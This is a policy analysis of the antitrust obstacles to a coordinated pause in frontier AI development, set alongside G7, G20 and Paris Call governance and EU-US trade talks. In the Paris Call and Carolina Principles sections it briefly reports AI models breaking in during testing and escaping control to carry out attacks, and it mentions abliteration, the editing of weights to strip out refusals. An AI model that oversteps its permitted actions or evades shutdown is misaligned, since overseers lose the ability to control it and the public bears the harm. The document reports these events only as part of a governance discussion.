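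Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares several ways for AI developers to pause. There is little antitrust risk if each developer decides for itself, but a company that pauses alone may lose its lead. A formal agreement between developers could be illegal per se because it limits output. A middle option, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an agreement.

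American enforcers have previously dealt with an agreement about the timing of new technology. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over equipment to reduce smog. The carmakers had agreed to cooperate on research and share patents. The government alleged that they had used this cooperation to delay the equipment's introduction, including by agreeing not to install it before certain dates. The defendants settled that October without admitting wrongdoing, and the court's decree barred them from restricting each other's decisions about when to install the equipment.

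No court tested the government's allegations, so the decree is a weak precedent. The carmakers were also accused of delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be delaying a technology that might be unsafe. However, the carmakers could describe their arrangement as responsible joint research, and AI developers might do the same. An agreement to slow safety research as well as capabilities would come close to what the government alleged in the smog case.

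American courts might allow a short delay if it were a small part of a genuine joint project, because they accept some restrictions that a legitimate venture reasonably needs. For example, two developers could share a testing laboratory and promise not to release a model during its 30-day examination. The courts would be much less likely to accept a six-month wait after the examination, or a limit on how much each company may improve its next model.

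Three European cases help to predict how the Commission would treat a longer delay.

| Case | What the competitors agreed | Their reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish beef (Court of Justice, 2008) | Processors would cut capacity by about 25%; those that stayed would pay others to leave | The industry had too many plants | A restriction by object, lawful only if it met Article 101(3) |
| Car emissions (Commission, 2021) | Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group would not compete to clean diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum | They were cooperating on exhaust-cleaning technology | Fines of €875 million |
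| Washing machines, or CECED (Commission, published 2000) | Makers with over 95% of European sales would stop producing and importing the least efficient machines | To save electricity and reduce pollution | Lawful under the four conditions |

The beef processors openly planned to reduce capacity in an orderly way, after a government task force had recommended the reduction. The Court of Justice held that their good intentions did not take the agreement outside Article 101(1). It sent the case back to Ireland for a decision on the four conditions, but the processors gave up in 2011 before getting one. A promise to hold back stronger AI models would probably also fall within Article 101(1), since it would limit what competitors produce.

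The car case is closer in subject. The companies had discussed the size of the tanks that hold AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Larger tanks would have allowed cleaner cars. The Commission had never before treated collusion purely over technical development as a cartel. But it told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including standardizing the tank's filler neck and discussing the fluid's quality. AI developers could similarly distinguish between agreeing on a shared test and agreeing on a shared limit.

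Developers would most want to use CECED as a precedent. The banned machines made up roughly a tenth of sales, and removing them reduced choice and could have raised prices. But the Commission calculated that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within nine to 40 months. It also estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost. Manufacturers could still compete on price and quality and sell machines more efficient than the agreement required, whereas a slowdown would restrict the best products instead of the worst.

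Developers would also struggle with the arithmetic. Suppose that 50 million paying users in Europe would value a new model at €5 a month more than the old one, and that the developers delay it for four months:

50 million × €5 × 4 = €1 billion

Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost those users €200 billion. The delay pays for itself if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by at least 0.5 percentage points, because 0.5 percent of €200 billion is €1 billion, the cost of the delay. If it reduces the probability by only 0.1 points, the benefit is €200 million and the agreement fails. The companies bear the burden of proof, and although the Commission could check the electricity savings of a washing machine, nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in the risk of an AI catastrophe.

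Rival developers would have a better chance of lawfully agreeing to a delay if they tied it to a specific test result. If a rule stops a model because it helped testers plan a cyberattack, officials can examine the test result. The developers can also argue more easily that the restriction is indispensable, because it ends once the developer has fixed the problem. A general limit on the speed of progress would probably not count as indispensable, since stricter testing of each model might achieve much of the same safety.

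Whether the agreement meets the fourth condition depends on who joins. If Meta stayed out, customers would still have a supplier competing at full speed, but the agreement would do less for safety. If every frontier developer joined, the agreement might do more for safety but would be harder to justify, because capability is one of the main things they compete on.

### Can the companies get advice first?

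In the United States, a company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and request a "business review letter", in which the department says whether it intends to sue. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2014, for example, the department used a business review letter to clear a platform through which companies could exchange details of cyberattacks.

In a letter of this kind, the department states only its present intentions. The letter does not stop a state attorney general or a group of subscribers from suing. The department also reviews only proposed conduct, so companies cannot get a letter for something they have already begun. A letter may therefore not be available for whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been doing for several weeks by mid-September.

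Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors that support national defence. Participants then have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defence, but it is unclear whether delaying commercial AI models would.

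The European Commission can issue an informal guidance letter if an agreement raises a new question and an answer would be useful to others. It made these letters easier to obtain in 2022 and issued the first two under the new policy in July 2025, one of them to port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together. A joint AI test would be a good candidate. The Commission will not answer hypothetical questions, so the developers would need a fairly complete plan. Guidance letters do not bind national authorities or courts, and the companies remain responsible for obeying the law.

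The Commission can also formally declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it. It has never used this power. Such a decision would give developers far more security than a letter, and a safety agreement between nearly all frontier developers might be important enough to justify one.

Encouragement from politicians gives no such security. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), American oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court replied that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. The government task force likewise gave the Irish processors no protection under Article 101(1). Developers that accept von der Leyen's invitation should therefore use the meeting to ask for guidance,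 since they could still be held liable for what they agree there.

### Would an American exemption work in Europe?

An American exemption would remove liability only under American law. The European Commission could still investigate the agreement, because a delay to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would affect millions of European customers.

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in *Wood Pulp* (1988). American pulp exporters belonged to an association that US law exempted from antitrust rules, and argued that the Commission should respect the exemption. The Court answered that American law permitted export cartels but did not require them. The exporters could therefore obey both legal systems by not forming a cartel. The same reasoning would apply to a US waiver for AI developers.

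EU competition law would be harder to apply if Washington ordered the companies to slow down. EU law does not hold companies responsible for conduct when a law leaves them no choice. The leading cases concern European governments, so it is uncertain how far this principle extends to a foreign order. But the Commission would still need to find an agreement, and companies that separately obey an order have not made one.

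Britain's CMA could also act independently. Since 2025 the British ban on restrictive agreements has covered agreements made abroad that are likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade in the UK. Ministers can exclude an agreement from the ban for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, and they did so for supermarkets during the pandemic. The CMA promises not to fine companies that discuss an environmental agreement with it openly and follow its advice. It could make AI developers the same promise, but its current guidance doesn't cover AI safety.

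Two agreements between the EU and the United States help their authorities coordinate. Under the first, from 1991, each side notifies the other when a case may affect the other's important interests, and takes those interests into account. Each side can also ask the other to act against conduct on the other's territory, which officials call "positive comity". The second, from 1998, explains when the side that made such a request should normally suspend its own case, but it doesn't cover mergers.

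Officials have rarely made formal positive comity requests. The best-known request came in 1997, when the Justice Department asked the Commission to investigate whether Air France and other airlines were disadvantaging Sabre, an American booking system. The Commission charged Air France in 1999, and the airline settled the following year by agreeing to treat Sabre equally.

The EU-US cooperation agreements would be useful if competition authorities on both sides wanted to examine a slowdown. The authorities could discuss theories, schedule inspections together and avoid contradictory remedies, but they can't normally exchange a company's confidential documents without its consent. Positive comity, under which one side asks the other to enforce its own law, would be useless against a slowdown that Congress had exempted, because the American agencies would have no violation to pursue. The Commission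 would have to consider American interests before starting its own case, but it could still go ahead. The UK is no longer covered by the agreements and works with the American agencies under separate arrangements, including a 2020 framework that also involves Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

Developers would therefore need clearance in each of Washington, Brussels and London for a joint delay. Without it, they could launch a new model on time in Europe but late in the United States, which would defeat the purpose of the delay and be politically absurd for Washington.

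### The case for a statutory exemption

Supporters of an exemption argue that only a statute can stop private lawsuits. A developer's lawyers have to consider triple damages, class actions and 50 state attorneys general, even if they expect to win. *Buist* makes this concern more credible, because the subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay. Developers also say competition makes it hard for any one company to be careful on its own. According to the complaint, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

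Opponents reply that companies have often used safety to restrict competition, as the steel producers did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about coordinated rollouts, and nearly all opposed a special exemption. Two argued against involving Congress. One thought a general statutory exemption was unlikely to produce a coherent result, and the other warned that technology might overtake the rules or short-term politics might drive them. Another contributor, however, wanted an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination and saw a slippery slope without it.

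Much depends on how an exemption is worded. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 let companies meet to discuss medicines and vaccines for health emergencies, but officials had to run the meetings, and the attorney general had to approve any resulting agreement. A similar law for AI would fit what Amodei asked for in his essay. It would allow frank conversation without letting the participants decide on their own how fast the industry should move. The broad exemption that Law360 describes would need much stronger evidence, and outsiders cannot judge it because the companies have not published a text.

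### The case for agency guidance

The Chamber's contributors mostly preferred guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into what should replace them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, urged the agencies to cover safety testing and technical standards in any new guidelines. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that most of the harm from uncertainty goes unseen, because it consists of projects that companies abandon before starting them.

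This damage is inherently hard to measure. Miller is less worried, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave developers more room than one would think from the argument over a waiver. Miller is probably right about vulnerability reports and common tests. Even Hanley and Rao, who oppose the exemption, propose a way to organise safety talks in the meantime.

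Guidance is quicker than legislation and easier to correct, but it cannot change the law. One of the Chamber's contributors objected that agencies should not weigh safety against competition, and that *Professional Engineers* may forbid them from doing so. If that is correct, guidance could explain how to run a joint test but could not make a joint delay lawful. Companies would also have to trust agencies whose leaders have already questioned the companies' motives.

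### The case for limits set by governments

A government could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself. If a law required every developer to stop when a model reached a certain dangerous capability, developers would not need to agree with each other. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near future. One of the Chamber's contributors similarly argued for rules set in advance, saying the major developers had shown they would not protect the public on their own.

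*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds a democratic argument. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can lead to a race to the bottom, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. A leading company may sincerely fear an accident and still benefit from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. A public authority would at least have to explain its decision to people outside the industry.

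The EU already has part of such a system. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that since August 2025 the AI Act has required much of what Amodei proposed. The AI Office can also restrict a dangerous model, but it must base each restriction on the risks of a particular model and cannot limit how fast the whole industry develops AI. A slowdown would therefore happen model by model, which may be too late if the danger comes from what a company does with a model before release.

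Critics of government limits say that officials move slowly and know less about the models than the developers do. Officials could set a threshold too low, which would deprive people of useful medicine and software, or too high, which would protect nobody. A national limit also leaves foreign developers free to continue. These objections apply at least as strongly to a private agreement, which would also leave outsiders free and which voters could not change. The more immediate obstacle is that the US government would have to impose the limit, and its president has already rejected it.

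## What can the G7 and other international forums do about AI governance?

The G7 and similar forums can agree on common ways to test AI models and report accidents, and they can persuade companies to make public promises. They cannot fine a developer or take a dangerous model off the market, so governments have to do that under their own laws. Two international texts from autumn 2026 offer rather different advice about those laws. In September, all members of the G20, a larger group that includes China and Russia, accepted US-backed principles that favour existing rules over new ones. In November, nine governments signed the Paris Call, a French-led declaration that favours common safety tests and independent checks.

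### How the G7 reaches agreement

The G7 presidency passes to a different country each year. Japan held it in 2023, followed by Italy, Canada and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. The host chooses the priorities, and officials known as sherpas negotiate the texts for their leaders. Because every member must accept the wording, one government can weaken a passage that the other six want. In May 2026, for example, the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States at a meeting of digital ministers. According to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), the final text covers the subject only in terms of energy consumption.

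The G7 has no formal powers and mainly coordinates policy, according to B.T.'s Danish report *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). It also has no permanent secretariat, so work that must outlast a presidency goes to ministers, standing expert groups, or the OECD, a Paris-based organisation that collects data and advises its mostly wealthy member countries.

### The Hiroshima Process

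Japan started the G7's main work on AI safety at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October that year, the leaders published eleven guiding principles for developers of advanced AI, along with a voluntary code of conduct that explains how to follow each one. Under the code, developers should test their models for serious risks before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, and protect the weights from theft. They should also share information about incidents with governments and each other.

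The code covers mostly the same topics as the EU's later Code of Practice but is far less specific. It sets no capability threshold for the models it covers, and it has none of the European code's deadlines for reporting incidents.

For more than a year, nobody outside the companies could easily tell who was following the G7 code. The OECD tested a common questionnaire in 2024, under Italy's G7 presidency, and opened the final version in February 2025. The questions cover seven areas, including how a company identifies risks, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised in advance to answer. Twenty organisations had reported by September 2025, when the OECD published an analysis of the answers.

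Many of the 20 were firms, such as Japanese telecoms and IT companies, that do not build the most capable models, so the total is a poor guide to how many frontier developers took part. The OECD also publishes the answers without checking whether they are true. A developer can describe its testing team at length and leave out what the team found. Still, companies have to answer the same questions in public, so a customer or a journalist can compare their answers and ask about the gaps. A false answer could also embarrass a company later or draw the attention of a consumer protection authority.

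### The competition authorities' separate work

The G7's competition authorities hold their own meetings, and they began to discuss generative AI in 2023, the year of the Hiroshima summit. In Tokyo that November, they warned that a few companies might control the chips, data and expertise that AI developers need, and that large technology firms might use bundling or exclusive deals to protect themselves from new rivals. In a longer statement in Rome in October 2024, they added concerns about partnerships between large firms and AI start-ups, and about pricing algorithms that could help companies collude. They also set out principles such as fair access to inputs, choice for customers and interoperability (the ability of different companies' products to work together).

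Four of the authorities (the European Commission, Britain's CMA, the US Justice Department and the FTC) had already issued their own joint statement in July 2024. They promised to examine closely any claim that interoperability requires sacrificing privacy or security, which is the issue in the dispute over opening Android to rival assistants. The statement is one of the few places where international competition officials have dealt with a safety argument. The leaders of the two American agencies at the time have since left office.

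Work on AI safety and work on competition have otherwise had little connection. None of the Hiroshima code's actions addresses market power, and the competition authorities have not explained how those actions fit with competition law. This gap matters most for information sharing. Under the code, rival developers should tell each other about risks and incidents, but competition law limits what they may share. A developer that wants to follow the code will find no guidance on where that limit lies in either the code or the competition authorities' work.

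The G7 is well placed to fill this gap because its competition meetings include the authorities that would bring most of the important cases. These authorities could publish a joint statement on what a lawful incident report contains. The statement would not bind courts or make a coordinated slowdown legal, but it would give a company's lawyers one text to work from instead of several. None of the nine statements that leaders adopted at their 2026 summit in Evian is about competition policy.

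### What the leaders agreed at Evian

The summit opened on 15 June 2026, three days after the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. On the last day, the leaders held a working lunch with AI executives on "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended the discussions with President Trump and the other leaders, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026).

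The guest list was also a statement about sovereignty. Newsday reported before the lunch that France had invited the heads of Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from Britain. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that an Indian company also took part. Some guests had a commercial interest in sovereignty. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said he wanted to extend his company's "sovereign AI" partnerships to every G7 country.

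The nine statements listed in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026) cover subjects including cancer, Ebola, critical minerals and drug trafficking, but none is about AI as a whole. The pre-summit volume *G7 France* had predicted that Evian would focus on improving AI safety and establishing strong international governance.

The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including its effects on the financial sector, productivity and jobs. They asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify best practices "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more. They set no deadline for any of this and did not mention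 testing models before release.

Choosing finance officials makes sense for some risks. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help criminals attack banks, and central banks have long experience of preparing for cross-border shocks. But a finance ministry has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a developer could lose control of it.

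The other AI commitments concern children. In their call on protecting minors online, the G7 leaders wanted chatbot providers to develop default safety settings, parental controls and ways to establish a user's age. They asked ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026. The same call supports common standards for assessing AI models, but the stated purpose is to evaluate "impact on minors' safety". This is a much narrower agreement than Bitter suggests. Bitter quotes the phrase about common standards as evidence that the leaders agreed on assessing AI in general, and concludes that the substance of the summit's digital commitments made up for there being fewer of them than the year before.

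### The "trusted partners" scheme

The discussion Europeans cared about most produced no text. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites diplomats who said that delegates had talked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the margins of the opening dinner, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the American ban on foreign access. The partners could be countries or companies. They would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

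Trump's executive order of 2 June had already used the phrase for organisations that get a new model early. The Evian idea would instead have let selected foreigners use models that Washington had closed to all other foreigners.

It makes a large difference whether the partners are countries or companies. If France were a partner, its government might decide which French hospitals and laboratories needed access. If companies were partners, a French bank might have a powerful model while the French authorities that test such models did not. In either case, Washington would presumably decide who stayed on the list of partners. The scheme would therefore have eased the effects of Europe's dependence in one crisis but left Europe just as dependent. A government that wanted to stay on the list would also have had another reason not to annoy Washington over digital rules.

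European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was conciliatory at the lunch. She praised American efforts to make developers release powerful models responsibly, and argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans used the best ones. "We use each other's trusted technology," she said. The Commission also wanted to study Mythos 5, which no European bank had been able to use. Macron wanted better international regulation of frontier models and a mark on AI content.

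The Europeans left without an assurance that Washington would warn them before the next cut-off, and without a published agreement on access. The Commission's access to Mythos came from a separate agreement with Anthropic. When Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June, the immediate need for the scheme disappeared, but the department can reimpose them.

Macron said the leaders had agreed to build a platform where democracies could set common standards and share what they learned about the security risks of AI, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work. Most of this is missing from the leaders' statement, which all seven countries approved. His account may well be accurate, but a member that changes its mind can more easily disown a host's summary than a text it negotiated.

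### What the Paris Call contains

The closest thing to Macron's platform was a meeting he hosted on 9 November 2026 for about 50 politicians, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the resulting declaration as a continuation of earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima Process and the Evian meeting. Of the G7 members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the declaration, which is not a G7 text.

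The most complete public version is the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which has three main parts and lists the signatories.

Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that escape human control. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test methods and results. They want to use an existing network of government AI institutes, which the United States helped to found in 2024.

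A shared reporting format would be useful even without shared limits. Two developers can both report that they tested a model for biological risks, even if one asked it multiple-choice questions and the other watched novices use it in a laboratory. A reader cannot compare the results unless the companies describe their methods in the same way.

On accountability, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. Governments acknowledge that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models. They also accept that a company needs clear lines of internal responsibility and safe ways for its researchers to raise concerns.

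The promise in this part that attracted the most attention is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down a model, "including during training and internal use". Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents at that stage, such as the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. Both companies have now promised to be able to stop a model in that situation.

The promise applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it does not help once a company has published a model's weights or a thief has copied them. The signatories acknowledge a related problem called abliteration, in which someone edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The signatories, several of which publish open models, call for attention to this risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but do not say how.

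The signatories want to classify incidents the same way and to warn each other quickly about serious cyberattacks and failures of control. Warnings could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between companies. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration's signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so they have not yet agreed that there should be one. Like the Hiroshima code, the declaration encourages rivals to share information but does not mention competition law.

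### Who signed, and who didn't

The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted ten companies and six states as signatories. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's text lists nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine of Stanciuc's ten companies, leaving out Sakana AI. The nine are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

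US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign the declaration. China, the EU, Germany, Italy, Google and Meta did not sign either, although one German and one Italian company did. The declaration relies on "competent national authorities" to set or recognise standards, and for many of the models in question the most important authority is either American or in Brussels.

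Britain's signature on the 2026 Call is a change from February 2025, when it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, had accepted that declaration. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security. The 2026 Call has far fewer signatories but deals directly with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

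According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA helped organise a 2025 campaign for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, and the Call falls short of that goal. It has no list of things a model must never do, and no level of danger at which all signatories would stop a release. It also has no deadlines or penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the signatories keep their promises.

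Several of the promises also have loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could read the second phrase as permission to keep doing what it was already doing.

The criticism is right about enforcement but less persuasive as an argument against signing. Governments may need a common testing format before they can set common limits, because they will struggle to agree on an acceptable level of risk if they measure it differently. If the signatories have not published comparable results a year from now, CeSIA's verdict will look fair on this point too.

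### The Carolina Principles

Ten weeks before the Paris meeting, the United States had used its presidency of the G20 to promote a different approach. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), ministers reached consensus on the Carolina Principles at Chapel Hill on 2 September. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that China and Russia were among those that endorsed them. The principles are not binding, and G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting them at a summit Trump will host in Florida in December.

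In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), governments "aim to" apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate and to limit new regulation to problems those rules cannot adequately address. They also aim to weigh what would be lost by delaying a useful technology and to offer regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision and with some rules suspended. The Star described the principles as a call for governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text contains no such line and never mentions AI by name.

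European governments could accept this without changing much. The AI Act already provides for sandboxes, and the Commission can argue that no existing law dealt with a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon. The ministers also agreed to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". Washington can cite that phrase against international control of AI, which it has openly opposed at the United Nations, but so can Europeans when Washington objects to European law.

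Michael Kratsios, who launched the principles, said that adopting them did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). That helps explain how countries with such different laws could agree.

The political message at the meeting was clearer than the text. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters there that governments should regulate actual harm, not "theoretical and hypothetical harm", and companies should take responsibility for safety. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission welcomed innovation but pointed to recent attacks by AI models that had escaped control. She wanted governments to prepare together for such risks, but admitted that agreement was hard to reach among so many countries.

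The G20 connected competition with safety, which the G7's two strands of work had largely failed to do. In the wider ministerial statement adopted that day, the G20 (2026) recognised that market competition, alongside standards, can help develop secure and trustworthy models. It also affirmed that consumers will decide through free competition which models suit them best. The mention of standards matters more than the rest of the passage, because consumers' choices do little to prevent harm to other people. The ministers did not say who should set the standards or whether they should be compulsory.

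Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom accepted both the Carolina Principles and the Paris Call. These positions are formally compatible because a government can rely on existing law in most sectors and still want independent tests for frontier models. But a text that the American and French governments can each read as support for their own policy gives a regulator little help with a hard case.

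### How the forums compare

| | Hiroshima Process | Evian summit | Paris Call | Carolina Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | G7 and EU; 20 organisations had reported by September 2025 | G7 and EU, with guests | Nine states and nine companies; no US, China or EU | All G20 members, including US, China and EU |
| Precision | Eleven actions and a common questionnaire; no risk limits | One paragraph on frontier AI; no deadlines for it | Specific on testing, shutdown and incidents; no dates or risk limits | General advice on all new technologies |
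| Verification | Companies describe their own conduct in public | None | Independent evaluation promised, with qualifications; nobody checks compliance | None |
| Effect on conduct | More comparable disclosure | No known change at developers | Too early to tell | No known change to any country's law |

The best evidence that a voluntary international text can change what developers do comes from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised there to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks, and xAI published a draft, within about a week of that date. They might have published eventually anyway, but the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. The promise was specific and had a date, and anyone could see whether a company had kept it. Several smaller signatories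 missed the deadline and suffered no obvious consequences.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the weakness of such promises. The company made the model available to the public in March 2025 but published a detailed safety report only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had honoured them. The commitments required transparency but set no deadline for reports, and no official body could decide who was right.

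The Paris Call would be easier to judge if it contained specific commitments with deadlines. Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise such as "We will publish our next model's test results in the common format by June." It is much harder to show that a company has broken a commitment to establish a framework, because the company can always say that the work is continuing.

### Small groups and voluntary promises

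A small group can agree on more specific statements. The G20's consensus text does not mention AI, whereas the nine governments in Paris named biological weapons and loss of control. Its members can also exchange sensitive test results, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, which few governments would share with the whole G20. Because few companies build frontier models, a group of only a handful of governments can cover most of those companies.

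The Paris group does not include the United States, the most important of those governments. It therefore has no direct authority over the headquarters of OpenAI or Anthropic and depends on the companies' consent or on each member's control over its own market. The G7 includes the United States but can do only what Washington accepts. It also leaves out China, whose companies build the strongest open models. Bitter considers this the main question Evian left unanswered. A group of democracies can reduce the risk from American and European models, but it cannot stop people from downloading Chinese ones.

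Critics of voluntary texts object instead that companies can choose which duties to accept. The table below shows which of three recent documents the leading developers signed.

| Company | EU Code of Practice | US pact of September 2026 | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes |
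| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |

No set of promises covers all the large developers. Meta signed only the American pact, and Google signed that pact but did not join the French declaration six weeks later. A company's absence does not prove that it objected to the contents, because the organisers also decide whom to invite and what to ask of them.

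The companies that sign a voluntary agreement may not be the ones that most need to improve. Suppose that three careful developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and that two careless ones each have a 10 percent chance. The expected number of accidents is 3 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.26 a year. If an agreement halves the risk of each company that signs, that number falls to 0.23 when only the careful three sign, and to 0.16 when only the careless two do. The numbers are invented, but whenever careful companies are more willing to sign, a voluntary agreement will do less than one would expect from its list of signatories.

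Binding law avoids this problem, at least within its territory. The AI Act applies to Meta even though Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. A treaty could in principle do the same across borders, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024. However, the convention is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national defence. A treaty with strict rules on frontier models would need the support of an American government that has rejected much weaker texts.

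Voluntary standards can also become part of binding law later. The AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate international standards. If the Paris signatories agree on a good test for loss of control, the AI Office could expect developers to use it, because the Act already requires state-of-the-art evaluation. Google and Meta would then be expected to use the test in Europe whether or not they had signed anything in Paris. This only works if the standard is detailed enough for a regulator to apply, which is another reason for these texts to be precise.

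What these forums can do also depends on who leads them next. The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027 and can keep frontier safety off the agenda, or limit the discussion to cybersecurity and access for allies. Britain takes over the G20 in the same year. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 summit. Britain has signed the Paris Call and employs experienced model testers, but it will need China, Russia and the United States to agree to the same text. They might accept a common format for reporting incidents, because each government would remain free to decide how to respond to them.

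## How do competition law and AI safety figure in trade talks between Europe and the United States?

The United States has offered Europe lower tariffs in exchange for softer digital rules, especially the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and has threatened new tariffs after EU fines on American platforms. The EU has kept bringing cases against American companies, although trade worries appear to have delayed at least one decision. The United States is not known to have made a similar offer over the AI Act's rules for powerful models. American officials dislike those rules too, but they also want Europe's help with AI supply chains and technology security.

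### How a domestic rule enters a trade negotiation

A tariff is a tax on imports, so two governments can easily exchange one reduction for another. A law like the DMA is harder to bargain over because its main purpose has nothing to do with trade. When such a law costs foreign companies money or forces them to change a product, trade officials call it a "non-tariff barrier". The government that objects can threaten tariffs on unrelated goods and offer to lower them if the law changes.

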